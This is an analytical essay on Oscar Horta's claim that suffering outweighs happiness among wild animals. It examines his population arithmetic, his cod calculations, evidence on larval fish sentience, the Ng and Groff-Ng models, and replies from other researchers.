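# Oscar Horta's "Debunking the Idyllic View of Natural Processes" and the Case That Suffering Outweighs Happiness in Nature

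## The idyllic view of nature and why most animals die young

In *Debunking the Idyllic View of Natural Processes* (2010), a paper in the journal *Télos*, the Spanish moral philosopher Oscar Horta argues that animals living in the wild suffer far more than they enjoy themselves, and that people who care about animals should look for ways to help them. He reasons that most animals die soon after they come into existence, typically from hunger or predation, so their lives contain a painful death and little else.

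Horta teaches at the University of Santiago de Compostela and works mainly on animal ethics. He credited the demographic point to two earlier writers, Yew-Kwang Ng and Brian Tomasik. In *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995), Ng, an economist, proposed a science of how well animals' lives go, defining welfare as enjoyment minus suffering. Horta took from Ng his figures for clutch sizes and the observation that nearly all of a large clutch must die when a population's size is steady. Tomasik is an American writer who signed himself Alan Dawrst in 2009. Horta cites an early version of his essay, and the Center on Long-Term Risk hosts a later one, *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering* (2009). Tomasik called the predominance of suffering "an open problem" in the title of the early version, but Horta claims in his abstract that the suffering of wild animals "vastly outweighs their happiness".

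He has restated the argument several times since. *The Problem of Evil in Nature* (2015) is a revised version of a Spanish article from 2011. He also revised the *Télos* paper for a Spanish-language book in 2017, and an Italian translation of that revision appeared as *Confutando la Visione Idilliaca della Natura* (2020). His conclusion hardly changes across these versions, though his account of the biology changes a good deal.

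### What people picture

Horta uses "the idyllic view of nature" to mean the belief that happiness outweighs suffering among animals in the wild. Someone can value nature without holding this view, because they think ecosystems or biodiversity have value in themselves or because people get food and pleasure from nature. Horta's question concerns only sentient animals, those that can have experiences that feel good or bad. He uses "disvalue" for whatever makes a state of affairs worse. Here that is chiefly suffering, though some theories add early death because it deprives an animal of good experiences it would have had. Speciesism means giving less weight to a being's interests, without justification, because of its species. Horta needs this term because a reader could accept all the facts about how tadpoles die and still reply that tadpoles do not matter.

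On Horta's account, people who hold the idyllic view know about predators, droughts and parasites but treat the harm they cause as interruptions in lives that go well on the whole. He thinks this is because of the animals they imagine. Asked to imagine a wild animal, people think of tigers, whales, elephants or cheetahs, which have few predators or none. If they do think of prey, they think of gazelles, and they picture adults. A grown gazelle may die horribly, but it has had years of grazing and company first, so one can easily suppose that the good outweighed the bad. The 2020 text explains that these examples are unrepresentative because most animals are invertebrates, most vertebrates are small (fish above all), and hardly any animal reaches adulthood.

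Horta cites no survey of what people imagine, so his diagnosis rests on its plausibility, which is considerable. But the diagnosis alone doesn't show that the idyllic view is false. Even if people formed their opinion of nature badly, by looking at elephants, it could still be true, and settling the matter requires evidence about the animals they left out.

Nobody has access to a frog's experience, so a sceptic might doubt that there can be evidence about whether wild animals are happy. Horta answers that such scepticism would undermine the idyllic view as well as his own, since both depend on claims about animals' experience. He also argues that we are not completely ignorant, because biologists know a great deal about what happens to animals and there are good reasons to think that many animals can feel. This knowledge allows what he calls "informed guesses", which, in a Bayesian spirit,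 should be held as strongly as the evidence warrants and adjusted as more comes in. Ng had already argued along these lines, pointing out that archaeology, cosmology and meteorology are sciences even though they also deal in quantities that are hard to measure. He suggested that researchers could study animals' choices, hormones and brain activity.

Not everyone sympathetic to wild animals accepts this. *The Unproven (And Unprovable) Case For Net Wild Animal Suffering*, a reply to Tomasik, grants that wild animals suffer but argues that nobody can show whether their lives are good or bad on balance, partly because it is difficult to compare happiness between individuals and between species. This is a serious objection to any confident claim about the overall balance of happiness and suffering. It has less force against the modest claim that a starving animal is probably suffering, and it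 doesn't affect the first half of Horta's argument, which consists of counting deaths.

### The equation and what Horta reads into it

To get from imagined animals to real ones, Horta introduces a standard equation of population biology, which Pierre-François Verhulst published in 1838:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here t is time, N is the number of animals in the population, and dN/dt is how fast N changes. The symbol r is the intrinsic growth rate, which is births minus deaths per head when the population is too small for crowding to matter. K is the carrying capacity, the largest population the environment can support. While N is tiny, the bracket is close to 1 and the population grows almost exponentially. As N approaches K, the bracket shrinks towards 0 and growth stops.

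Horta defines K in this way but then uses it differently. He treats r as the number of offspring an animal has, and K as what determines the share that survive. On this reading of the equation, a population can succeed in two ways. In K-selection, animals have few young and invest heavily in each, through long gestation, care and teaching, so each has a high chance of survival. In r-selection, animals have very many young and invest little in any of them, so few survive. Horta admits that this is a simplification and that many animals combine the two, but he thinks the contrast gives a fair picture.

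The equation does not support this reading, because K is a number of animals, such as 1,000 frogs, whereas a survival rate is a fraction. Colorado State University's *Lecture 6* (2017), a set of course notes on crowding in animal populations, gives an example in which the birth rate falls and the death rate rises as the population grows. K is the population size at which the two rates are equal, about 93.5 animals. Births and deaths could both be few or both be many at that size, depending on the curves for the two rates, so K alone is not enough to tell which.

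The growth rate r is the birth rate minus the death rate, so it doesn't show how many offspring animals have or how many die young. Suppose each animal in one population produces an average of 0.6 young a year, and the yearly death rate is 0.1 per head. In another population, each animal produces 100 young a year and the death rate is 99.5 per head. Both have an r of 0.5. If both also have a carrying capacity of 1,000, the equation gives each a growth of 125 animals a year at a size of 500. The two populations follow the same curve, even though mass death occurs only in the second.

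One of Horta's inferences is backwards. He writes that the lower the value of K (the carrying capacity), the more animals die, but a higher carrying capacity means more deaths. Suppose a pond supports 100 adult bullfrogs, half of them female, and each female lays 10,000 eggs once and then dies. Of the 500,000 eggs, 100 become the next generation of adults and 499,900 die. In a pond that supports 1,000 bullfrogs, 4,999,000 die. The proportion that die is the same in both ponds.

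Horta repeats the misreading of K in later work. In a 2015 footnote he still describes K as, ultimately, the odds that each new individual survives, and the revised text published in Italian in 2020 keeps the claim that a lower K means more deaths. The error doesn't undermine the conclusion he draws from the equation, because that conclusion follows from a much simpler point, which he also states.

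### Replacement

No population can grow forever. According to the University of Texas course page *Population Growth and Regulation*, a population's average rate of increase over a long period must be zero, or it will either die out or drive others to extinction. In a population of steady size, each parent therefore leaves on average one offspring that grows up to replace it. For a species with two sexes in equal numbers, that means two surviving offspring per female.

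If a female has F young over her life and two survive to adulthood, the share that survives is 2/F and the share that dies first is 1 − 2/F. For a bullfrog that lays only one clutch of 10,000 eggs, this means 9,998 of them, or 99.98%, never become adults. When a female has four young, half die before adulthood. The table adds lifetime figures from a passage by Fred Hapgood reprinted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's essay.

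| Female | Young in a lifetime | Survivors if numbers are steady | Share that dies before adulthood |
|---|---|---|---|
| One with four young | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Lioness | 20 | 2 | 90% |
| Pigeon | 150 | 2 | 98.7% |
| Mouse | 1,000 | 2 | 99.8% |
| Bullfrog laying once | 10,000 | 2 | 99.98% |
| Trout | 20,000 | 2 | 99.99% |

The lioness is a large mammal that nurses and guards her young, the sort of animal people have in mind when they picture nature as kind. Yet on the table's figures, nine in ten of her cubs never grow up. Early death is the norm in any species whose females have more than a handful of young, not only in frogs and fish, and one can see this without sorting species into types.

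Real populations rise and fall, but this barely changes the share of young that die when clutches are large. If the bullfrogs doubled in number every generation, which they could not do for long, four eggs in 10,000 would produce adults instead of two, and 99.96% would still fail. For the female with four young, the same doubling would mean that none of her offspring died, so the result depends much more on population growth when broods are small. Using one clutch in place of a lifetime's total understates the share that die. Ng's figure of 6,000 to 20,000 eggs for the bullfrog is for a single brood, and a female that breeds in three summers loses a still larger share.

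Horta argues that natural selection does not reduce this waste because resources are limited and evolution favours whatever passes on genes, so more animals come into existence than the available food and shelter can keep alive. Ng adds that doubling a clutch does not double the number of survivors, and beyond some point a bigger clutch may reduce it. Selection therefore tends to favour the clutch size that leaves the most survivors, regardless of how many young die, except where their deaths reduce the number of descendants the parents leave.

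### The biologists' quarrel with r and K

Horta took his two strategies from a theory that biologists had largely given up by the time he wrote. Reznick, Bryant and Bashey (2002) recount its history in *r- and K-Selection Revisited*. In 1967 Robert MacArthur and Edward Wilson imagined an island that animals have just reached. While food is plentiful, selection favours the animals that turn it into offspring fastest, which is r-selection. Once the island fills up, selection favours those that manage best with scarce food and many rivals, which is K-selection. The letters referred to uncrowded and crowded conditions, which favour different traits. Three years later Eric Pianka, in a list he had drawn up for an elementary class, associated small bodies, early breeding, many young and short lives with r-selection, and the opposite traits with K-selection. The list also included survival patterns,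 and r-selection was often marked by heavy losses early in life. Horta's association of r-selection with early death therefore has a respectable source in Pianka's list of correlates, but it does not come from Verhulst's equation.

Pianka's list did not follow from MacArthur and Wilson's idea, and tests contradicted it. Laurence Mueller and his colleagues bred fruit flies for many generations at high or low density. The crowded lines became better competitors, as MacArthur and Wilson would have expected, but did not evolve the life histories on Pianka's list. In the 1970s, the biologist Stephen Stearns complained that researchers were labelling species r or K from a rough description, without checking what limited their numbers. In his 1992 book *The Evolution of Life Histories*, he called the explanation "suggestive and influential but incorrect", a judgement Reznick and colleagues quote.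 He also warned that simple explanations are rare in this field.

Models based on the ages at which animals die replaced the theory. They generally predict that animals will breed earlier and invest more in reproduction when adults face the greater danger, while the basic versions predict the opposite when the young do. In these models, death at particular ages helps to shape how a species reproduces, whereas Horta presents early death as a by-product of how species reproduce. Causation runs in both directions. His argument is compatible with this, because the surplus young die either way.

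In *Life history classification*, an animal welfare report from Rethink Priorities, the ecologist Kim Cuddington criticizes advocates for relying on r- and K-selection to claim that most wild animals have bad lives, since the theory's foundations have been discredited and most species lie somewhere between its extremes. Marine turtles, for example, live long and lay many eggs, a combination the theory does not allow for. One analysis of more than 2,000 species of fish, birds and mammals found that fecundity was linked to other traits in opposite directions in mammals and fish. For fish and insects, biologists often prefer schemes with three extremes instead of two, one of which describes long-lived animals that lay many eggs and whose young survive much better in some years than in others.

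Cuddington is right that calling an animal "r-selected" doesn't establish how long it lives or when it dies. For that, one has to look up the species. But a turtle that lays thousands of eggs over a long life still replaces itself only once, so the objection defeats the classification but doesn't affect the arithmetic. Horta seems to have reached much the same view. In the 2015 footnote, he acknowledges the critics and says that he relies only on the basic claim that some animals maximise the number of their offspring and others their offspring's survival. In the later revision, he replaces the labels with plain descriptions of those two patterns and adds a passage on birds and rodents, which have sizeable broods and also look after them. Other advocates have moved in the same direction. *Three preconditions for helping wild animals at scale* uses a scale from fast to slow life histories,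 and the *Wild animal suffering video course* from Animal Ethics, which Horta later co-founded, begins with fitness and the timing of events in an animal's life.

Replacement determines how many young fail to take their parents' place, but not when they die. A species could in principle lose most of its young just before maturity, after months of tolerable life, so field data are needed in addition to the arithmetic to support Horta's phrase "shortly after they come into existence". Failing to breed also does not always mean dying young. Ng's table lists 25,000 to 35,000 eggs for a bald-faced hornet queen, but most of those that develop become workers, which grow up, forage for the colony and never reproduce. Finally, "most animals" has to mean most of those that ever begin life, because a count of the animals alive at one moment gives more weight to those that live longer.

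Horta says that this pattern holds for most invertebrates, fish and amphibians and for many reptiles, which together make up nearly all animals. It can hold even when a species doesn't produce thousands of young. Ng's table lists 75 to 200 eggs per female for the housefly, so if the population is steady, between 97% and 99% of them never become breeding adults. For the great many species like these, Horta's demographic premise holds, since the typical animal dies before it breeds, often very early in life.

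The same arithmetic applies to oak trees. An oak drops thousands of acorns and replaces itself about once in its lifetime, yet nobody concludes that woodland is full of suffering. Horta himself says that many of the bullfrog's 9,998 lost eggs die before they can suffer. The arithmetic gives the number of early deaths, but not how many of them an animal feels, or for how long and how badly.

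## Counting the suffering: the example of the Atlantic cod

An animal that dies painfully within hours or days of becoming sentient has had little time to enjoy anything. Horta concludes that such a life contains more suffering than happiness. Since nearly all sentient animals live lives like this, he infers that suffering far exceeds happiness in nature as a whole. Animal Ethics illustrates the point about individual lives with an animal that starves without ever managing to eat, so that starving is the main thing it experiences.

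That much is plausible for a single life. The step from single lives to the total is weaker, because most lives could be bad even if happiness outweighed suffering overall. Suppose that all 9,998 of the bullfrog's young that die could feel, and that each suffered for one minute. Together they would suffer for just under seven days, while the two survivors may live for years.

Horta considers the objection that lives that end so early are too brief to contain much suffering. He also considers the objection that many animals with large broods have very simple nervous systems and may not be sentient at all. He accepts that both points lower the amount of suffering one should expect, but he thinks so many more animals die in infancy than survive it that suffering still outweighs happiness.

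In 2015 Horta also conceded that sentience probably develops gradually, so many of the young may feel only dimly, and that some have a few good experiences before they die. He replied that mild suffering still counts and adds up to an enormous amount across a huge number of animals. Mild pleasure adds up in the same way, though, so if a larva feeds for a week before it starves, its small satisfactions belong in the total too.

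### The 2010 calculation

Horta uses the Atlantic cod of the Gulf of Maine to show that numbers outweigh both objections. The gulf held about 33,700 tons of cod in 2007. He assumes an average weight of 33.7 kg, which he admits is too high, to get a total of one million fish, and he treats them all as adults. A cod can lay from a few thousand to several million eggs, and he assumes 2 million. He gives each egg a 0.1 chance of becoming a codling (a young fish) and each codling a 0.1 chance of being sentient. He also supposes that a codling suffers for ten seconds before it dies.

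1,000,000 cod × 2,000,000 eggs × 0.1 × 0.1 × 10 seconds = 200 billion seconds

That is about 6,338 years of suffering each time the cod spawn. Over sixty years of annual spawning, the total for this one species in one stretch of sea would be about 380,000 years.

The multiplication is correct, but it assumes that every cod lays eggs. If half of them are male, the total falls to 100 billion seconds, or about 3,169 years.

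More seriously, he never compares the total with the adults' lives. Divided among a million adults, 200 billion seconds is 200,000 seconds each, or about 2.3 days. An adult that survives from one spawning season to the next lives for a whole year, so the young's total suffering lasts about 0.6% as long as the adults' lives. To equal the adults' wellbeing, that suffering would have to be about 158 times as intense. If only the females lay eggs, the figure is about 316. The number of cod in the gulf makes no difference, since more adults would mean proportionately more young.

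So the example establishes a large total of suffering, but the total happiness could be even larger. Horta calls his assumptions "extremely conservative", which would strengthen his case if they still showed that suffering outweighs happiness, but they don't. Even if every codling were certain to be sentient, the suffering would come to only 23 days per adult per year.

### The revised calculation

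Horta changed the figures when he revised the paper in 2017. In a note he explains that the old estimates seemed too moderate.

| Input | 2010 | Revised | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cod that lay eggs | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | × 0.5 |
| Eggs per spawning | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 | none |
| Chance that an egg reaches the stage he counts | 0.1 (codling) | 0.5 (hatching) | × 5 |
| Chance of sentience | 0.1 | 0.9 | × 9 |
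| Suffering before death | 10 seconds | 600 seconds | × 60 |
| Total | 200 billion seconds | 270 trillion seconds | × 1,350 |

Horta's new total is about 8.55 million years of suffering per spawning. (He uses slightly too many seconds in a year, and the correct number gives 8.56 million.) This time he divides the total among 500,000 mothers, which gives 17.1 years of suffering for each year that a mother lives. He adds that suffering would still exceed enjoyment if an egg's chance of producing a sentient animal were 17 times lower.

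That margin is too generous because it leaves out the fathers' adult lives. Including them halves the figure to about 8.6 years of suffering per year of adult life. If the chance of producing a sentient animal were also 17 times lower, the young would suffer for only about half a year per adult year, and happiness would outweigh suffering if the two were equally intense.

The balance of 8.6 to 1 is still negative. The largest change behind it is the sixtyfold increase in how long each animal suffers, from ten seconds to ten minutes, and Horta gives no source for either figure. With the revised probabilities, and with fathers included, the two sides balance when each sentient young fish suffers for about 70 seconds. With the 2010 probabilities, they balance at about 53 minutes. Both results assume that the suffering of the young is as intense as the well-being of the adults. A larva swallowed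 by a predator may suffer for less than a second, while one that starves may take days to die. The balance therefore depends heavily on how young cod die, which neither version examines.

The comparison with adults matters more because Horta grants, in the revised text, that adult animals' lives plausibly contain more enjoyment than suffering, despite troubles such as disease, thirst, hunger and stress. He thinks this cannot make up for what the young go through. Animal Ethics is less willing to grant that adults enjoy more than they suffer, and warns that they too may suffer for long periods. If so, the total for adults is less than a full year of wellbeing, and a shorter period of suffering among the young would outweigh it.

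### When a young fish can feel pain

The revised version also counts cod from hatching, whereas the 2010 version started with codlings. It raises the chance that the youngest cod counted are sentient from one in ten to nine in ten, on the ground that larvae already have a centralised nervous system. For this Horta cites two works on young cod, neither of them about pain. One covers the development and mortality of embryos, and the other is an atlas of larval anatomy.

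There is substantial evidence that adult fish feel pain. Rey Planellas, Saraiva and colleagues (2026) report in *Fish welfare in a changing world* that some bony fish have nerve endings that respond to injury much as those of mammals do. Fish injected with acid may stop feeding and breathe faster, and painkillers reduce these changes, more so at higher doses. Fish also learn to fear a light or sound that precedes an electric shock. Sceptics object that fish have no cerebral cortex. The reviewers answer that a region of the fish forebrain, the pallium, corresponds to it, but they warn that researchers have repeated very few of these studies in other species.

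Much of the work on larvae concerns the zebrafish, a small laboratory species. According to Animal Ethics' *The development of sentience in juvenile animals* (2021), a young zebrafish has about 100,000 neurons, compared with 10 million in an adult. Within a couple of days of hatching it hunts, and it moves less in bright places, where predators could see it more easily. Harmful stimuli can leave larvae less active for days. Animal Ethics takes this as a sign of conscious pain, because a reflex lasts only a moment. It also says that very little research has directly addressed when sentience begins.

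Experiments with painkillers provide some further evidence that fish larvae feel pain. In *Fingerprint Analysis and Comparison of Activity Differences of Crude Venom* (2025), a study of cone snail venoms, larvae exposed to acetic acid swam an average of 2,750 mm in 20 minutes. Larvae that also received the painkiller tramadol swam 1,850 mm, and those that received the anaesthetic lidocaine swam 2,020 mm. But a drug that merely made larvae sluggish would have had the same effect. In a 2018 experiment by Peter Steenbergen, described in the review *Do opioids provide adequate analgesia for surgical coeliotomy in teleost fish?* (2025), electric shocks made larvae move less, but giving them the opioid buprenorphine beforehand lessened the drop. This result is harder to attribute to sedation, which alone would not keep larvae moving.

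Even this result does not settle whether larvae feel anything. *Advancing Zebrafish (Danio rerio) Welfare Using Immersion Analgesics* (2025) explains that an animal can detect harm and react by reflex without feeling pain, and that an opioid might act only on the detection. In *Fish sentience denial* (2018), Lynne Sneddon and her colleagues defended a study of pain relief in larval zebrafish against sceptics. The philosopher Jonathan Birch replied in *Degrees of sentience?* (2018), treating larval sentience as a possibility and arguing for a framework that assigns degrees of protection.

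We can learn little from the law about when fish larvae begin to feel. European and Dutch rules do not protect zebrafish larvae until they feed independently, about five days after fertilisation, according to the ethics statement in *Investigating the Role of Zebrafish Retinoschisin Homologs Rs1a and Rs1b* (2025). *Becoming Legal Animals* traces this threshold to expert opinion in a field with few experiments, so the threshold is not separate evidence that feeling begins then.

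Findings from zebrafish a few days old also may not apply to newly hatched cod. Animal Ethics notes that most fish hatch in an undeveloped state, in which signs of sentience are less likely. Knowt's *Notes on Wild Fish welfare*, an unsigned set of study notes, outlines a counterargument to Horta. It holds that the youngest larvae are probably not sentient and most larval deaths happen at that stage, so the good lives of surviving adults probably outweigh the suffering of the young. The notes are a weak source, but the argument identifies a gap in the revised sum, because a 0.9 chance of sentience is hard to defend for newly hatched fish, and many of those that die may not live much longer.

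The 2010 figure of 0.1 for the chance that a codling is sentient looks low, given what adult fish can do. But the 0.1 chance of becoming a codling looks high, because fish that lay millions of eggs typically lose most of their young as eggs and larvae. A better estimate would give, for each stage, how many of the young die, how likely they are to feel it and how long they take to die.

### Averaging over births and over time

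Luke Hecht, a researcher at Wild Animal Initiative and Durham University, has proposed a general method for such estimates. In 2021 Hecht, in *The importance of considering age when quantifying wild animals’ welfare*, defined "welfare expectancy" as the total welfare that an average newborn will experience over its life:

W₀ = Σ dₓwₓ

Here x is the age at death, dₓ is a newborn's chance of dying at that age, and wₓ is the net welfare in a life of that length. The sum runs over every possible age at death. Multiplying the welfare typical of each age by the share of newborns still alive at that age, then adding up the products, gives the same result. Infancy gets full weight because every newborn lives through some of it, while an adult year is weighted by the small share of newborns that reach it.

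On Horta's 2010 figures, each adult cod has 20,000 sentient young a year, and nearly all of them experience nothing but ten seconds of suffering. If adults fare well all year, with wellbeing as intense as the young's suffering, and we leave out the time survivors spend growing up, more than 99.9% of sentient cod have net-negative lives. Yet the welfare expectancy is positive, equivalent to about 26 minutes of wellbeing per newborn. On the revised figures, with fathers included, it is negative, equivalent to about nine minutes of suffering. The overwhelming majority of lives are bad in both cases, so we cannot infer from that majority, as Horta does, that suffering outweighs happiness.

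Welfare expectancy is total welfare divided by the number of births. Dividing the same total by the animals' combined lifespan gives the quality of an average moment, which is what an observer would find by sampling a steady population at random times. A long-lived adult counts for far more in this second average than a larva that lives for ten minutes. The two averages always have the same sign, because they divide the same total, but they can rank populations differently. If every animal lived twice as long at the same quality of life, welfare expectancy would double, but the quality of the average moment would not change.

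Hecht also proposes an index that compares welfare at the ages most animals live through with welfare over a full-length life. He sets average welfare over the longest possible life at 1, calculates welfare expectancy on that scale and divides it by life expectancy. A result below 1 means that average welfare is lower in typical lives than in a full-length life. Most of 152 populations of fish, birds, mammals and reptiles had a life expectancy of only 10% to 30% of the species' maximum, so the difference could be large. However, the index cannot show that suffering outweighs happiness, because it only measures welfare relative to a full-length life. Hecht chose a relative measure because little is known about absolute welfare in the wild.

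To apply any of this, one needs to know how bad dying is, and Hecht thinks death may need to be counted separately. He cites a study of right whales in which stranded animals had far higher levels of stress hormones in their faeces than those caught in fishing gear, which in turn had far higher levels than whales that ships had killed quickly. Causes of death evidently differ in how stressful they are. But the comparisons he cites mostly concern deaths that people caused, and he says that much more research is needed before anyone can judge the lives of animals that die young.

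### Whether early death is itself a harm

Horta argues that early death may also be bad in itself for the animal, apart from any suffering, because it deprives the animal of good experiences. This is the usual reply to Epicurus, who held that death cannot harm us since we do not experience it once we are dead. On this view, death can harm an animal that does not understand that it exists through time, as long as the animal is capable of good experiences that death prevents.

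Counting the harm of death could change the conclusion about the cod. If each codling loses a good adult life, the losses are vastly greater than the ten seconds of suffering, and even the 2010 figures would yield more disvalue than value. They still wouldn't show that suffering exceeds happiness. Horta keeps the two claims separate and presents the harm of death as an addition his conclusion doesn't need, but the 2010 figures make it more necessary than he thought.

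Utilitarians may object that this counts the same thing twice, since a shorter life already adds less happiness to the total. The codling also probably loses only a few more days of life, possibly spent hungry, because another predator would probably have caught it soon if the first had missed. The loss is large only if we compare its death with survival to a good adulthood, which almost no codling reaches. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, whom Horta cites on the harm of death, would discount the loss further, because he thinks death matters less for a being whose mind is only weakly connected to its own future.

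## How intensely short-lived animals suffer and enjoy

Whether suffering outweighs happiness for the cod depends on how intensely the young suffer compared with how much the adults enjoy their lives, and clutch sizes don't show either. Nobody can measure these intensities directly, so people have tried to infer them from evolutionary theory and from how animals live and die.

### Ng's Buddhist Premise

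In the 1995 paper from which Horta took his clutch sizes, Ng also tries to derive the balance of suffering and enjoyment from natural selection. He begins by asking why animals suffer at all, since they would still have a reason to eat if starving were merely less pleasant than eating. He answers that feelings use energy and tissue, and that each further unit of a feeling uses more than the last. A moderate reward combined with a moderate punishment therefore takes fewer resources to separate success from failure than a doubled reward would. He thinks the energy and tissue that feelings require also explain why we feel neutral most of the time.

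Ng then lets failures outnumber successes. For each animal that survives and breeds, n others fail. The successful one feels enjoyment E, at a cost of C_E, and each failure feels suffering S, at a cost of C_S. Selection favours the widest gap between the two fates, E + S, because the gap is what motivates the animal. The budget is C_E + nC_S, in which the cost of suffering appears n times because n animals bear it. The best division of the budget satisfies

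nE′(C_E) = S′(C_S)

where the prime marks the extra feeling that one more unit of cost produces. With 1,000 failures per success, one more unit of cost in each failure must produce 1,000 times as much feeling as one more unit in the success. Because returns diminish, that can only happen while the suffering is still slight compared with the enjoyment.

Ng called this trade-off a kind of "God-made fairness" between species. But he thought the number of failures would more than offset their milder suffering. He concluded from a diagram that total suffering, nS, exceeds total enjoyment, E, whenever failures outnumber successes, provided that the two cost curves have the same shape and returns diminish. He named this result the Buddhist Premise, and warned that it was controversial and its assumptions needed scrutiny.

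### The error in the proof

Twenty-four years later Ng and a co-author, Zach Groff, found that the diagram had misled him. Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, keep the equation above but show that Ng's conclusion doesn't follow from it. Suppose each feeling equals its cost raised to the power a, where a lies between 0 and 1 so that returns diminish. The equation then makes C_E larger than C_S by a factor of n^(1/(1−a)), and raising that factor to the power a gives

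E = n^(a/(1−a)) × S

Ng's diagram had two unsuccessful animals for each successful one. If a is 3/4, the successful animal enjoys 8S and the two unsuccessful ones together suffer 2S, so total enjoyment exceeds total suffering.

The exponent a describes how quickly returns diminish. Doubling a feeling's intensity takes about 2.5 times the resources when a is 3/4, four times when it is 1/2, and eight times when it is 1/3. The table gives results for a species with 1,000 failures per success, using one failure's suffering as the unit. Its last column compares this species with one that has one failure per success and the same resources per animal.

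| a | Enjoyment of the one success | Suffering of the 1,000 failures | Which prevails | How much milder each failure's suffering has become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 | Enjoyment, by a million to one | About 5.6 million times |
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Neither | About 32 times |
| 1/3 | About 32 | 1,000 | Suffering, by about 32 to one | About 3 times |

In all three cases, each animal that fails suffers less intensely than each successful animal enjoys, because punishing nearly every animal takes far more resources than rewarding one in a thousand. The cases differ in whether suffering becomes milder faster than the number of sufferers grows. In general, Groff and Ng show that total suffering exceeds total enjoyment if the square of the cost function also has diminishing returns. The square of a cube root does, but the square of a square root is a straight line,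 so total suffering and total enjoyment are equal in the middle row.

There is some evidence that returns diminish, such as the way animals get used to a repeated stimulus, but none on whether they diminish fast enough for suffering to outweigh enjoyment. Groff and Ng think a logarithmic function is plausible, because whether people notice a difference depends on how large it is relative to the things compared. For example, they can tell a 10 cm line from an 11 cm line, but not a 100 cm line from a 101 cm one.

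Even then the answer depends on a quantity, αM, whose value nobody knows for a cod or a fly. M is the budget of resources per animal, and α governs how much feeling a given amount of resources produces. Suppose there are 1,000 failures per success. If αM is 3, total suffering is about 91 times total enjoyment. If αM is 0.5, the best solution is to devote no resources to suffering, so the failures feel nothing and enjoyment prevails. (The published formula would require a negative amount of resources for suffering here, but it too makes enjoyment prevail.) The balance switches from enjoyment to suffering when αM is just above 1.

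### What the correction means for Horta

Horta never uses the Buddhist Premise. He infers that suffering is prevalent from the fact that most sentient animals die early and painfully, and he cites Ng on reproductive strategies, clutch sizes and whether animals have experiences. The correction therefore doesn't remove any of his premises. Groff and Ng still list his 2010 paper among the works whose conclusions they say need to move towards agnosticism, partly because it cites Ng's paper.

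In "Debunking the Idyllic View of Natural Processes," Horta assumes that a painful death is no less painful in a species where almost every animal dies that way. He discusses whether the young are sentient and how briefly they suffer, but not whether their suffering is less intense in species with higher mortality. In 2015 he accepted that the young may suffer only mildly, but thought there would be so many of them that suffering would still outweigh happiness. By his revised figures for cod, however, happiness would outweigh suffering if the young's suffering were a ninth as intense as the adults' wellbeing.

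The correction gives no evidence that intensity actually falls. Groff (2019) announced the result in a post, *How much do wild animals suffer*, and called both models "likely to be deeply flawed", partly because evolution depends on its own past and ecosystems keep changing. Tomasik commented on Groff's summary that he gave such arguments little weight, and Groff agreed. Tomasik thought it better to watch videos of wild animals, read about their lives and judge what they seem to feel, although people who do this may read human emotions into the animals.

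### Sea turtles and mayflies

In February 2026, the researcher Lukas Gloor replied to people who had concluded from this work that very common suffering must be mild. He finds this plausible for mayflies. An adult mayfly lives for a day or two and does little but mate, so it would gain little from pain that made it protect an injured leg. Sea turtles also lose most of their young, but a surviving hatchling may need its limbs for 50 to 80 years. Every turtle that breeds has survived the dangerous early stage and learned from pain for decades. Selection therefore preserves the capacity for pain, and Gloor sees no reason why a hatchling should feel less pain when a bird eats it.

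This is a serious objection because the model assumes that selection can adjust the suffering of animals that fail separately from the feelings of those that succeed. But both are the same kind of animal, with the same nervous system, and nothing marks out in advance which hatchlings will survive. The model could still be right if the capacity to suffer grew with age. Gloor doubts that animals would evolve to feel pain only after the dangerous stage, but nervous systems do develop gradually. His objection is therefore stronger for turtles, which can crawl to the sea when they hatch, than for fish that hatch barely formed.

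Gloor also argues that the model, which concerns rewards and punishments for particular outcomes, does not fit hunger, thirst or anxiety. These are ongoing states that direct an animal's attention. Hunger cannot fade just because it is common, since an animal that got used to it would stop looking for food. Gloor expects such states to be unpleasant more often than pleasant, because there are many more ways for a body to go wrong than to go right. He is right that hunger has to persist, but it need not be intense. It only has to outweigh the animal's other urges, and a faint hunger could do that if all the animal's feelings were faint.

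Gloor's examples also include chronic pain. An animal can do nothing about a parasite in its gut, and arthritis in old age barely affects how many young it leaves, so selection does little to reduce either kind of suffering. He sees no equally common state of chronic bliss to balance them, because a blissful animal would neglect what keeps it alive. Chronic pain matters most for animals that live long enough to carry parasites for months or to grow old, so it casts doubt on the assumption in Horta's revised calculation that adults are happy. Gloor does not conclude that suffering prevails. He recommends either staying uncertain or studying the lives of representative animals.

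### How bad deaths are, and what fills the days

In *Positive Wild Animal Welfare*, the philosophers Heather Browning and Walter Veit (2023) challenge what they call the "hellish" view of nature, beginning with how animals die. Predators usually kill quickly, often with a bite to the skull or neck, because prey that is still alive may escape. African wild dogs and hyenas do eat animals alive, but their prey rarely resist much, possibly because shock has numbed them. The explorer Livingstone remembered feeling dreamy when a lion caught him, and he noticed his injuries only afterwards. Rats exposed to a cat become less sensitive to pain, and a drug that blocks opioids reverses the effect, so their bodies seem to produce a painkiller.

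Browning and Veit explain this by the function of pain, which is to make an animal avoid harm and rest while it heals. During an escape, pain would only hinder it. Some people who survive attacks report shock and others report extreme pain and terror, but Jeff McMahan, whom Browning and Veit cite, thinks evolution makes pain the more likely experience for prey. The rat experiment doesn't rule out his view, because fear triggers the painkilling, and an animal that feels little pain may still be terrified. Browning and Veit accept that starvation, unlike an attack, can last for days or weeks, though they expect it to be less intense.

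They have a stronger argument about how long dying takes. Fifteen minutes of agony is a tiny part of a life that lasts several years, and it outweighs the rest only if the agony is extreme or the rest was barely worth having. They acknowledge that this may not hold for an animal that lives for a few days.

Many writers believe that prey live in constant fear, because prey breed less and feed in different places when predators are present. Browning and Veit reply that an animal can be cautious without feeling afraid. Constant stress also damages health, so natural selection should limit it. In laboratory studies, rats and mice remained anxious after long exposure to predators, but they had little chance to escape.

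They weigh the bad moments against pleasures that other writers leave out. Animals that get hungry and cold can also enjoy eating and the comfort of a warm den. Young animals play, and evidence from natural opioids suggests that birds enjoy singing. Exploring may be pleasant in itself, and being alive may be too, since an animal that enjoys its existence has a reason to prolong it.

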